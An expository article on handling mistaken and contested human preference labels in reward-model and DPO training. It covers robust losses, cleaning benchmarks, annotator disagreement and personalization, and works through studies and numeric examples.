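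*CleanRM* (2026) also uses two error rates, one for good responses marked bad and one for bad responses marked good. It applies them to ratings of single responses, which are easier to collect from a product's users than comparisons. Its main theorem is that when the error rate on an item is high, ordinary training pulls the reward model towards the wrong label, so the model memorises the error instead of learning the preference.

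Systematic errors aren't always worse than random ones, however. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) corrupted the labels in HelpSteer2 and tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench. With systematic shifts in the labels, accuracy stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, against 84.3% with no added noise. Random labels lowered accuracy gradually. A shift that affects all kinds of responses alike gives a reward model no false pattern to learn. Errors are dangerous when they are tied to something in the text, such as its length or a confident tone.

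### A training formula that expects flips

A robust loss is a training penalty designed to reduce the harm from wrong labels. The simplest kind assumes one flip rate, meaning that every comparison has the same chance of being labelled the wrong way round. In an early example, Christiano and colleagues assumed that annotators answer at random 10% of the time. This amounts to a flip rate of 5%, because half of all random answers are right by chance.

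Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, give each comparison its own flip rate. Their method, flipping-aware DPO, works as follows:

1. The chatbot in training supplies p, the probability that an annotator who made no errors would pick the recorded response. This is the same quantity as in ordinary DPO.
2. A second, much simpler model estimates ε, the probability that the label on this comparison has flipped. It uses six features: the average and the difference of the two responses' lengths, of how predictable the chatbot finds them, and of their implied scores. Long or convoluted text is harder to judge, so the model can learn to expect more flips there.
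3. The two numbers give the probability of the label as recorded, (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p), and the penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability.
4. Training alternates between the two models. The flip model trains first, because neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise individual errors.

The strength with which a comparison then moves the scores is

(1 − p) × (1 − 2ε)p / [(1 − 2ε)p + ε]

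In ordinary DPO it is just 1 − p, which is why a surprising label has so much influence. The table shows how the new formula changes this:

| Estimated flip rate | Strength for a surprising label (p = 0.2) | Strength for an expected label (p = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 30% | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | −0.14 | −0.21 |

When the expected flip rate is zero, the surprising label has eight times as much effect on training as the expected one. At 30%, it has only three times as much. At 50%, the comparison has no effect, and above 50% it pushes the model in the opposite direction, as if the label had been swapped. The method can therefore weaken, delete or flip a label with one formula. Older robust versions of DPO, such as cDPO and rDPO, apply the same correction to every comparison, so they can't weaken some labels while deleting or flipping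 others.

Xu and colleagues tested the method by artificially flipping some labels in two datasets. UltraFeedback has AI labels, and HH Golden is an offshoot of Anthropic's data in which the chosen and rejected responses are easy to tell apart. Accuracy is the share of clean test pairs that the small chatbot Pythia-1B ranked correctly. The win rate is how often another language model judged the chatbot's responses after DPO to be better than those it gave before.

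| Dataset | Labels flipped | Accuracy, DPO | Accuracy, flipping-aware | Win rate, DPO | Win rate, flipping-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 0% | 68.22% | 73.05% | 67.00% | 66.85% |
| UltraFeedback | 40% | 51.87% | 70.77% | 64.35% | 69.80% |
| HH Golden | 0% | 98.89% | 99.61% | 87.00% | 88.70% |
| HH Golden | 40% | 58.63% | 98.83% | 26.85% | 78.60% |

Ranking 98.83% of pairs correctly after training on data with 40% wrong labels is a striking result, but the test suited the method. Xu and colleagues used a logistic model, the same kind that the method fits, to choose which labels to flip, and flipped those with a flip probability above 80%. The wrong labels therefore followed a more regular pattern than human mistakes probably do. They made the task harder by giving the method only the length features, but these were evidently enough, since its estimates had a correlation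 of 0.94 with the true flip probabilities.

The rows with no added flips are closer to real use, because their only errors are those already in the data. In those rows, the method improved accuracy on UltraFeedback by almost five points but made little difference to the win rates.

A robust loss also cannot distinguish mistakes from real disagreement, because both can produce the same votes. Xu and colleagues assume that people share one underlying preference and that noise comes from external causes such as distractions. If people disagree most about long answers, the method will estimate a high flip rate for them and treat some real preferences as errors.

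### Source-Aware Cleaning

Yeh and colleagues took the opposite approach in the October 2024 version of their study. They changed the data and left the training formula alone. Their method, Source-Aware Cleaning, gives each kind of suspect comparison the treatment that suits its most likely cause, going by how many of the eight reward models agreed with the label:

- Where no model agreed, it flips the label, because mislabelling was the most common problem the team found there.
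- Where few models agreed and the comparison comes from the harmlessness data, it removes the pair, because both responses are often bad.
- Where the disagreement seems to be a matter of taste, it keeps the label.

The rules work on groups, so they don't diagnose any single comparison. A correct label that all eight models dislike still gets flipped.

The team then trained one chatbot on the cleaned data and another on the original data, using supervised training followed by DPO. GPT-4o compared their responses to 100 prompts, and the chatbot trained on cleaned data won or tied 77% of the time. That figure overstates its advantage because it includes ties. If 20% of the comparisons were ties, two equally good chatbots would each win or tie 60% of the time. With 100 prompts, the margin of error is about 8 points either way. The cleaned data probably improved the responses, as judged by GPT-4o,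 unless ties were very common.

A ninth reward model, which was not on the committee, scored the responses of chatbots trained on differently cleaned versions of the data:

| Treatment | Average reward |
|---|---|
| No cleaning | 5.30 |
| Remove labels that no model agrees with | 5.49 |
| Flip labels that no model agrees with | 6.00 |
| Remove labels that no model or few models agree with | 7.14 |
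| Flip labels that no model or few models agree with | 7.40 |
| Source-Aware Cleaning | 7.32 |
| Remove labels that one particular reward model rejects | 7.22 |
| Remove labels that GPT-4o rejects | 6.53 |

Source-Aware Cleaning clearly beat no cleaning, but a cruder rule did just as well. Flipping every label that fewer than half of the models agreed with gave a score of 7.40. This is 0.08 higher than Source-Aware Cleaning, too small a gap to show that the cruder rule is better. The rule reverses about 43,600 labels, a quarter of the dataset, regardless of why the models disagreed with them. It flips contested preferences to the side that the models favour, and in both-bad pairs it replaces one bad chosen response with another. If diagnosing why models disagreed with a label had caused the improvement, skipping the diagnosis should have lowered the score.

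Most of the gain also came from removing comparisons on which a few models matched the human label. Removing only the labels that no model matched raised the reward by 0.19, and removing the next group as well added another 1.65. Using only the reward model that best predicted the Anthropic-HH labels, instead of the full committee of eight, made little difference.

Yeh and colleagues also report an accuracy of 83% for the model trained on cleaned data and 72% for the one trained on the original, each "on its test set". If the first model's test set was also cleaned, the two figures aren't directly comparable, because cleaning makes a test easier. Suppose a model ranks 720 of 1,000 original test pairs correctly but agrees with only 11 of the 71 labels that were unanimously rejected. Flipping those labels turns 60 of its errors into correct answers and 11 correct answers into errors, which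 raises its total to 769. Removing 80 harmlessness pairs, of which it had ranked 30 correctly, leaves it with 739 out of 920, or 80%, even though the model hasn't changed. A fair comparison would test both models on the same pairs, ideally ones that careful people had checked.

### Thirteen methods on four datasets

A year later, Yeh and Li ran a much broader test called PrefCleanBench. It covers 13 cleaning methods, which find suspect comparisons in five main ways:

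- GPT-4o scores both responses and rejects the label if the rejected response scores higher.
- Eight reward models trained on the dataset itself flag the pairs with the smallest average gap in favour of the chosen response.
- A committee of six public reward models votes, and a label counts as wrong if all of them reject it or, in another version, if more than half do.
- A language model measures how much the prompt helps to predict each response, and flags pairs where the response has little to do with the prompt or where the chosen response compares badly with the rejected one.
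- A tagging model keeps only 6,000 complex or varied prompts and never looks at the labels.

Most of these come in two versions, one that removes the suspect comparisons and one that flips them. Yeh and Li applied all 13 to Anthropic-HH, UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF and HelpSteer2, then trained Llama 3 8B on each result with supervised training and DPO. A separate reward model again scored the responses:

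| Treatment | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Remove if most models reject the label | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Flip if most models reject the label | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Remove if all models reject the label | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| Flip if all models reject the label | 6.84 | 4.02 | 3.20 | 5.37 |
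| Remove if GPT-4o rejects the label | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| Flip if GPT-4o rejects the label | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Keep only complex prompts | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |

Removing the labels that most models rejected gave the highest reward on all four datasets. It also beat training on the uncleaned data in 26 of 28 cases with seven other training algorithms in place of DPO, and in 11 of 16 cases with four other base models. Most of the failures with other base models were on HelpSteer2.

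Cleaning in general was far less reliable. Across all 13 methods and four datasets, cleaning lowered the reward in 30 of 52 cases, so a developer who picked a method at random would probably have done better to leave the data alone.

One of the seven other algorithms was rDPO, which uses a robust loss that allows for randomly flipped labels. Without cleaning, it earned a lower reward than plain DPO on every dataset, and removing majority-rejected labels improved its reward on every dataset. In this test, at least, the robust loss did not make cleaning the data unnecessary.

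### Why removing usually beats flipping

PrefCleanBench tests both removing and flipping suspect labels with five of its methods for finding them, counting the two voting rules as separate methods. Removing led to a higher reward than flipping in 16 of the 20 comparisons across the four datasets.

Yeh and Li attribute this to the different reasons labels are unreliable. Flipping is the right remedy only when the annotator mislabelled the pair. Suppose 40 of 100 suspect labels are mistakes, 20 are correct and 40 belong to pairs in which both responses are bad. Flipping all 100 corrects the 40 mistakes, makes the 20 correct labels wrong and leaves 40 pairs with a bad response marked as chosen. Removing all 100 loses the 20 correct labels but does no other harm.

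The results for unanimously rejected labels in Anthropic-HH fit this account. Many of these labels seem to be mistakes, and flipping them did better than removing them (6.84 against 6.28). Removing did better for majority-rejected labels, which presumably include a smaller share of mistakes.

The PKU-SafeRLHF results fit less well. Flipping labels by either vote cut the reward to about 3.2, half of what the chatbot earned with no cleaning. The reward models may have been wrong about those labels, so that flipping taught the chatbot the opposite of what people wanted. That can't be the whole explanation, though, because removing the unanimously rejected labels cut the reward almost as much, to 3.27. Yet removing the majority-rejected labels, which include all of the unanimously rejected ones, gave the best result in the table. These two results are hard to reconcile, whether the unanimously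 rejected labels were good or bad. Two further reward models also gave low scores to the chatbots that did badly, so the low scores aren't specific to one reward model. An unstable training run is a possible cause, which could be tested by repeating the experiment several times.

Other results in PrefCleanBench also rise and fall without a clear pattern. When Yeh and Li removed 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of Anthropic-HH by the gap in reward, the average rewards were 6.14, 5.93, 6.33 and 6.06. These swings suggest that differences of a few tenths mean little, including the gap between Source-Aware Cleaning and the crude flipping rule. Noise may also explain much of the 0.56 by which flipping beat removing on the unanimously rejected labels.

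Yeh and Li's explanation for why a committee beats GPT-4o is also doubtful. They read 100 comparisons from Anthropic-HH on which the committee and GPT-4o disagreed, and found that the paired responses were usually similar in quality. They argue that when both responses are harmful, a single judge has to choose one and will keep the pair about half the time, whereas a committee gives mixed votes and is more likely to remove it. But removal takes at least four votes out of six. If each model voted at random, that would happen 34% of the time, less often than the single judge's 50%. Correlated votes could bring the figure closer to 50%, but not above it unless the models leaned against the label overall, so the committee must have some other advantage.

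Keeping only complex prompts discards more than 95% of Anthropic-HH without checking any labels, yet it earned a higher reward than no cleaning. In GPT-4o's evaluation, it was the best of all 13 methods on that dataset, with 76% wins or ties compared with 70.5% for removing majority-rejected labels. Better prompts alone can therefore account for some of the benefit of cleaning, and the committee also tends to reject comparisons with poor prompts. None of the 13 methods removes the same number of comparisons at random, which would be the simplest way to check how much of the gain comes from finding bad labels.

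### Judging cleaned data with similar models

When reward models clean the data and another reward model scores the result, a higher score may only mean that the chatbot has moved closer to what reward models favour. Suppose the models on a committee all favour long, structured answers. They will reject labels that favour short ones, the cleaned data will favour long ones, and a scorer with the same preference will give the chatbot a higher score, even if every original label was correct. This would also explain why flipping a quarter of the Anthropic-HH labels to match the models' preferences did so well.

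To guard against this, Yeh and Li used a scorer that was not on the committee and repeated the scoring with two other reward models. One of these ranked removal by majority vote first on all four datasets. The other ranked it first on two, and scored no cleaning slightly higher on UltraFeedback. But all three scorers could still share biases with the committee. The team also compared GPT-4o's verdicts with human judgements on 50 pairs of responses and reports high agreement, which is reassuring but covers only one method on one dataset.

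The results count against the simplest version of the objection, that GPT-4o favours chatbots trained on data it cleaned. GPT-4o cleaned the data in two of the methods and judged the chatbots from all of them, so such favouritism should have put those two near the top. On Anthropic-HH, their win-or-tie rates were only 49% and 57%, among the lowest.

However, GPT-4o's win-or-tie rates are also too lenient to be strong evidence. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the chatbot trained on majority-flipped labels earned half the reward of the one trained on uncleaned labels, yet GPT-4o judged that it won or tied 55% of the time.

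Tests with fixed answers avoid the problem because they don't depend on a reward model's scores. Djuhera and colleagues took five open datasets and removed the pairs whose labels conflicted with one reward model's scores, then tested chatbots on 14 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, code and following instructions. The average score rose by 0.5 to 1.5 points for all five datasets and both base models, which is the best evidence that such labels do harm.

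Removing disputed pairs was not enough, however, when the team built a new mixture from all five datasets. When it selected pairs only by whether the reward model agreed with the label, the Llama chatbot averaged 51.7, below the 54.0 it reached with the best original dataset. Adding filters for prompt quality and task balance raised the average to 56.0. The benchmarks leave out most of what annotators disagree about. They can measure whether a chatbot gets better at arithmetic, but not whether it gives better advice to someone whose friend is grieving.

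### Asking people to look again

People who recheck a label can find out why it looks wrong, which none of the automatic methods can do. Yeh and colleagues propose human rechecking for the labels that all the models reject, but they didn't test it.

In the invented dataset of 1,000 comparisons from the previous section, all the models reject the same 67 labels, of which 40 are mistakes, 24 are contested preferences and 3 are correct. Flipping all 67 would fix the 40 mistakes, but it would also create 3 new ones and reverse 24 honest preferences. People who reread the 67 comparisons could fix the mistakes and leave the other labels alone. The models' votes would still save a great deal of work, because 67 comparisons chosen at random would contain only about five mistakes.

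What to do next would depend on what the readers found:

| Finding | Treatment |
|---|---|
| The label is a clear mistake | Flip it |
| Both responses are unacceptable | Remove the pair, or write a better response |
| Nobody has a real preference | Remove the pair |
| Careful people differ | Keep the disagreement on record |
| The label is right and the models are wrong | Keep it |

The readers who recheck the labels shouldn't know the original label or how the models voted. Wu found that people readily defend choices they never made, so they might just as readily defend a label presented as correct. The readers would also need the option to call both responses bad, and enough time to look up factual claims. The original annotator is the best person to ask about a slip, but the annotators of a dataset from 2022 usually can't be reached.

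The main argument for automatic cleaning is that it saves time and money. Yeh and Li estimate that GPT-4o can check all of Anthropic-HH for about $350, and that a committee of six reward models needs less than six hours on four graphics processors. Reviewing the roughly 12,000 unanimously rejected labels by hand, at two minutes each, would take one person 400 hours, or 1,200 hours in total if three people read each label. That is a lot of work for a university team, though a company that trains chatbots could easily manage it.

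Rechecking only the labels that contradict the models' predictions would miss every mistake that the models share with the annotator. Including a random sample of the other labels would help catch these mistakes. It would also give reviewers no reason to assume that every label they see is wrong.

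## Keeping contested preferences in training

Correcting a mistaken label repairs the data, but changing a contested label to match the majority removes an honest preference and trains the chatbot as if everyone agreed. The harm depends partly on how much the outvoted people cared, which a binary choice doesn't record.

### When the minority cares more

Suppose 60% of users gain 1 unit of benefit from response A and none from response B, while the other 40% gain 10 units from B and none from A. If everyone picks the response that benefits them, A wins 60% of comparisons and becomes the chosen response under a majority vote. But A's average benefit is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 units, compared with 0.4 × 10 = 4 units for B, so a chatbot that learns to give A provides only 15% of the average benefit that B would.

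This calculation assumes that benefits are comparable across people, so that one user's gain of 10 outweighs a gain of 1 for each of nine others. Not everyone accepts that assumption. Even if it holds, the picks alone aren't enough to determine which response has the higher average benefit. If the minority gained only 1 each from B, each person's pick would stay the same, but A would have the higher average (0.6 against 0.4). B has the higher average only if the minority gains more than 1.5 each.

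*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a company that trains a college admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers. Most of them have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts students who need the money. The paper also proves that no method that learns only from comparisons between responses can always rank them by average benefit, even with unlimited data.

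Asking people how strongly they prefer a response supplies some of the missing information. In the 60/40 example, if "slightly better" counts as 1 and "much better" as 3, B wins by 1.2 to 0.6. But people use such scales differently, and anyone who knows that strong answers count for more has a reason to exaggerate. *ResponseRank* tests other signals of strength, including response time and agreement among annotators. Using agreement raised accuracy on RewardBench by 3 percentage points over an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. But agreement isn't the same as strength. In the 60/40 example, low agreement would suggest a weak preference, although 40% of users strongly prefer B.

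How consistently people choose also indicates how strong their preferences are. If 60% of users gain 1 from A, the other 40% gain 10 from B, and each user follows the Bradley-Terry formula, the first group picks A 73% of the time, while the second almost always picks B. A then gets about 44% of the picks (0.6 × 0.73), so B wins even though most users prefer A.

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) prove a limit on how much this can help. They define distortion as the best achievable average benefit divided by the average benefit a method delivers. Benefits run from 0 to 1, and β measures how reliably people pick the response that benefits them more. With one comparison per user, no method can guarantee a distortion below about β/2. RLHF and DPO can do worse, with a distortion of at least about β. Their distortion can grow exponentially with β when training keeps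 the chatbot close to its starting point.

An alternative called Nash learning reaches the β/2 limit. It is designed to find a mix of responses that no other mix would beat in a head-to-head vote. These results describe worst cases and don't predict how a typical chatbot would perform. When there are only two responses, Nash learning also follows the majority.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

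Hidden context is anything that affects people's picks but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's income. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that ordinary preference learning with hidden context ranks responses by Borda count, a score used in voting. A response's Borda count is its average win rate against the other responses. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model that can assign any scores.

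The Borda count is not the same as majority rule. Suppose that 60% of people rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, and 40% rank them B, C, A:

| Response | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Suppose a majority prefers response A to both B and C, but B gets the highest score because it is everyone's first or second choice. B may be a good compromise. However, A would score higher than B if C were removed from the data, even though nobody prefers C to B. The order of two responses can therefore depend on whether a third is included.

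The rule also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If A's supporters pretended to prefer C to B, the averages would be 60% for A, 50% for C and 40% for B, and A would win.

The Borda count gives some weight to strength of preference, because a response that people love tends to beat many others, but it usually gives too little weight to extreme benefits and harms. This hurts low-income students in the Pell Grant case. In other cases it could be a safeguard, since catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. The Borda count and the average benefit rank responses in the same order when hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response, but the rankings can differ when some responses divide people more than others do.

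### How reward models score contested pairs

Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models score contested pairs differently, using 500 held-out pairs from each of MultiPref and HelpSteer2. One model trained to predict HelpSteer2's combined ratings scored the two responses 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed on a winner. The gap was 1.22 when annotators diverged, 1.34 when some strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other, and 0.86 when most called a tie. The model therefore scored strongly contested pairs more like clear wins than like ties.

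A developer might try to find contested pairs by looking for small gaps. The researchers measured how well this works with AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the detector ranks a randomly chosen contested pair as more likely to be contested than a randomly chosen pair that isn't. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

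| Type of reward model | AUROC on MultiPref | AUROC on HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, one score per response | 0.40–0.49 | 0.48–0.49 |
| Mean and variance, earlier training method | 0.549 | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, improved training method | 0.615 | 0.582 |
| Classifier that predicts ratings | – | 0.648 |

The standard models did no better than chance, even when trained on every annotator's label instead of the majority label. Their scores below 0.5 are odd, because the average gap was somewhat smaller on contested pairs than on clear wins. A possible explanation is that the other pairs included ties, which have the smallest gaps.

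The mean-and-variance models represent each response's score as a bell curve, and a wide curve predicts disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues' earlier training method uses only which response each annotator preferred. Zhang and colleagues also used ties and whether each preference was slight or significant, and their version predicted annotators' picks as accurately as a standard model did. The classifier predicts how likely each rating from 1 to 5 is, and flags responses likely to receive both 1s and 5s.

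Even 0.648 is weak. In HelpSteer2, about 150 of every 1,000 pairs have significant preferences on both sides. If the detector's scores for contested and other pairs follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that catches 75 of those 150 would also flag about 250 other pairs, so fewer than a quarter of the flagged pairs would be contested. The detector could help someone choose pairs to send to more annotators, but it isn't accurate enough to identify contested pairs automatically.

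### Keeping one label or recording the split

Source-Aware Cleaning keeps contested labels unchanged, which is better than flipping them to match the majority. If 60% of people prefer short answers across many similar prompts, the original labels preserve that 60/40 split, while flipping every minority label would turn it into 100/0. But keeping a label doesn't mark the pair as contested. Each comparison still has one winner, so the reward model can learn about the split only by pooling similar comparisons.

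Recording disagreement takes more data. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that anonymous forced picks show the overall direction of preference but not why people disagree, as the earlier example of a 70% majority suggested. A developer therefore can't tell from the picks alone whether to average out raters' wavering, personalize for groups with firm preferences or ask the user.

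Two additions to the data can. One is an option to abstain, which shows how many people have no preference. The other is repeated comparisons by the same annotator, which give

persistent disagreement = 2 × (how often two people disagree − how often one person disagrees with themselves)

For two equal and firm camps, this is 2 × (0.5 − 0) = 1. If everyone chooses at random, it is 2 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0. The method needs many labels. Saravanan and colleagues tested it only on simulated data, with 512 ordinary labels per comparison and up to 64 more of each special kind. MultiPref has four labels per comparison, so a developer would have to pool many similar comparisons to estimate these quantities.

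A cheaper option is a soft label, which records the share of annotators who picked each response. For a 60/40 split, the Bradley-Terry penalty becomes

−0.6 log P(A over B) − 0.4 log P(B over A)

If a soft label records that 60% of people prefer response A, the training penalty is lowest when the model gives A a 60% chance of winning, which is a score gap of 0.41. With a hard label for A, the penalty keeps falling as the gap grows. Soft labels therefore stop the model from becoming overconfident, but A still gets the higher score, so the chatbot learns to favour A. A small gap can mean either that people disagree or that everyone finds the two responses about equally good. When people have no real preference and choose at random, soft labels record their choices as disagreement unless the developer first removes those comparisons.

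Soft labels have had mixed effects on accuracy. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model on MultiPref with soft labels and with majority labels. Soft labels gave lower accuracy on RewardBench (71.7% against 75.9%) but higher on PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences (59.3% against 57.1%).

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) uses soft labels to train several reward models instead of one. If 60% of annotators prefer response A, about 60% of the reward models should score A higher. Each reward model is used to train a separate chatbot, so some of the chatbots reflect the minority's preference. The method doesn't require information about who the annotators were, but someone still has to decide which chatbot each user gets.

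### Reward models that predict a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested distributional reward models, which predict a range of scores for each response, on Anthropic-HH. The dataset suits the test because, when a reward model is trained on all of it, the training data doesn't mark which labels are about helpfulness and which are about harm. The text explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data alone and 77% for the harmlessness data alone, but only 53% for the two together. This drop shows that the models detected the conflict between the two kinds of labels even though the labels weren't marked.

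The researchers then used the predicted range to guard against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on all the data scored the jailbroken response higher than a safe one 25.1% of the time. The rate was 32.1% for one distributional model when it ranked responses by their average score. Ranking them by a score from the bottom 1% of the predicted range cut the rate to 13.4% and left accuracy on the helpfulness data unchanged at 66.2%.

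The same pessimism would do harm in the 60/40 example. B's benefit averages 4, but is 0 for some people and 10 for others, with a standard deviation of 4.9. A's benefit averages 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.49. If the developer scores each response at one standard deviation below its average, A scores 0.11 and B scores −0.9, so A ranks higher. Penalizing disagreement gives people who object to a response something like a veto. That is useful when they object because the response is dangerous, but not when it does nothing for them and helps others a great deal.

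Comparisons alone also don't determine the size of the variance. Suppose two responses have average scores of 2 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 1. A mean-and-variance model gives the first a 76% chance of winning. Doubling all four numbers gives exactly the same chance, so the data fit both sets equally well.

Fang and colleagues solve this with two anchors, which are fixed quality thresholds, one low and one high. The training data also records whether each response clears each threshold. The probabilities of clearing the two thresholds determine the average and standard deviation of a response's quality. If the thresholds are −1 and 1, a response with an 84% chance of clearing the low one and a 16% chance of clearing the high one has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the chances are 69% and 31%, the average is still 0 but the standard deviation is 2.

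The mathematics is sound, but the anchors in the experiments came from models rather than people. The researchers scored every response with an existing reward model or a language model and set the anchors at fixed points in the range of scores. The variance may therefore partly reflect how hard it is to predict another model's score, rather than how much people disagree.

The results are also hard to interpret. Training on MultiPref with anchors from one language model gave higher accuracy than the soft-label Bradley-Terry model on RewardBench (80.4% versus 71.7%) but lower accuracy on PPE-P (58.2% versus 59.3%). None of the three baseline methods learned from the outside model's scores, so some of the gain on RewardBench may come from copying a stronger judge. Fang and colleagues also found that choosing responses by a pessimistic score gave better results, as measured by a separate "gold"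 reward model. That model gives each response a single score, so the test can't show what happened to minority preferences.

A bell curve has one peak, so it can't represent a response worth 0 to some people and 10 to others. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) produce many possible scores for each response, using the technique by which many image generators turn random noise into a result step by step. These scores can form several peaks, and they did so more often for responses on which human annotators disagreed more. Training on plain comparisons is less informative, because the researchers made up the target scores with a fixed gap between the chosen and rejected responses, and those targets contain no information about groups with different preferences.

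### Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization

Instead of representing disagreement, a developer can reduce its influence on training. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, presented such a method at ICML 2026. They call it Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization, or RGPO, and it needs several labels per comparison:

1. Each annotator's label becomes a vote for A, for B or for a tie.
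2. The method assumes that every comparison has one true answer, which nobody observes. It estimates how often each annotator gives each answer when a particular answer is true. It then uses these estimates to work out the most likely true answers, and repeats both steps until the results settle.
3. An annotator's reliability is their average rate of giving the inferred true answer. Comparisons whose most likely answer is a tie leave the training set.
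4. For the rest, the method measures how far the annotators agree, giving more weight to reliable ones and ignoring ties. The agreement score s runs from 0 for an even split to 1 for a unanimous vote. The comparison's DPO penalty is then multiplied by ½(tanh(s) + 1).

If all the annotators are equally reliable, the formula gives these weights:

| Votes | Agreement score | Weight in training |
|---|---|---|
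| 4 to 0 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 3 to 1 | 0.19 | 0.59 |
| 3 to 2 | 0.03 | 0.51 |
| 2 to 2 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

An evenly split comparison therefore keeps more than half the influence of a unanimous one, although the researchers describe its weight as "minimal". Their appendix mentions normalizing the weights to between 0 and 1. If that means rescaling them so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, an even split would get no weight.

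RGPO has a larger effect in step 3. Counting all annotators equally produced ties in 12% of comparisons in each dataset, whereas RGPO inferred ties in 29% of MultiPref comparisons and 32% of HelpSteer2 comparisons, and removed them. Huang and colleagues describe the additional ties as noisy samples, but their examples of low agreement are matters of taste. In one, four people split evenly between two lists of ways to keep food warm. In another, annotators disagreed about how to continue a story about two warring duchies.

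The method did improve results on two benchmarks that compare a chatbot's answers with those of GPT-4. These are the win rates for Llama 3 8B after DPO on MultiPref:

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| Full RGPO | 38.3% | 46.6% |
| RGPO without reliability estimates | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| RGPO without agreement weights | 37.5% | 45.4% |

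Most of the gain comes from the reliability estimates, which determine both the labels and which comparisons to drop. RGPO used about 19% fewer comparisons than ordinary DPO, so part of the gain could come from dropping close calls. Huang and colleagues tested another filter, which removed labels that annotators weren't confident about, but it removed only 4% of the labels. Gains also varied by model, and with Qwen2.5 7B the Arena-Hard score after DPO fell from 78.2% to 77.1%.

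### Does down-weighting remove noise or minorities?

It can do either, and RGPO can't distinguish between the two. Suppose that three annotators compare 100 pairs of long and short answers. Two always prefer the long answer, the third always prefers the short one, and nobody makes a mistake. RGPO would infer that the long answer is always right and that the third annotator has a reliability of zero. The third annotator's votes would then have no weight in step 4, so every comparison would look unanimous. In step 2, those votes would even count as evidence for the long answer, because if an annotator is always wrong, the answer they reject must be right.

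This treatment would be right if the third annotator had misread the scale and pressed the wrong button every time. But an annotator who really preferred the other responses would cast the same votes, and would count as unreliable only because of the assumption that there is one true answer. The effect would be milder in practice, since real annotators don't oppose the majority on everything and the average estimated reliability in MultiPref was 0.65. Someone with unusual tastes would still lose influence, though. Huang and colleagues say that they don't mean the inferred answer to be objectively correct, yet training uses it as if it were. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators, so the researchers used each label's position in the list instead, and the resulting reliability scores don't describe individuals.

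*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) applies a similar idea to reward models built for cultural minorities. It gives a minority annotator's label less weight the more strongly a global reward model disagrees with it, on the grounds that large disagreements are more likely to be errors. This is reasonable for mistakes, but the preferences that most distinguish a minority from everyone else also produce large disagreements. The method therefore reduces the weight of the labels that make a separate reward model most necessary.

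The problem is worse with one label per comparison, as in Anthropic-HH. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, give each label a weight between 0 and 1 and reduce it when the model contradicts the label. A weight of 0 reverses the label. They also prove a limit on how well any such method can work. Suppose that the true score gap is known and a label is equally likely to be correct or flipped. The best possible test then errs with probability

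1 / (1 + exp(score gap))

For a 60/40 pair, the gap is 0.41 and the test is wrong 40% of the time, which is barely better than guessing. The error rate falls to 10% for a 90/10 pair, but this holds only if everyone shares one underlying preference, which flipping-aware DPO also assumes. If 10% of people actually prefer the other response, reversing their labels wrongly counts them as agreeing with the majority.

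Keeping minority labels in training doesn't help if a later step averages the predictions learned from them. One model in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* learned to predict each annotator's label separately, then averaged its predictions to classify a post. Like the study's other models, it matched the majority label on roughly 70% of disputed posts.

It is fairer to down-weight annotators for contradicting themselves, as in *RobotEQ 3.0*, than for disagreeing with others. An annotator who consistently prefers short answers would then keep full weight, but few datasets have the repeated comparisons this requires.

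### Personalizing, asking and setting a policy

All of these methods give a reward model better information about disagreement, but a chatbot must still give each user an answer. In the 60/40 example, personalization gives A to the 60% who want it and B to the rest, for an average benefit of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 10 = 4.6, compared with 4 if everyone gets B. This assumes the chatbot always identifies a user's group correctly. If it does so only 80% of the time in each group, the average falls to 3.7. It needs at least 87% accuracy to do better than giving everyone B.

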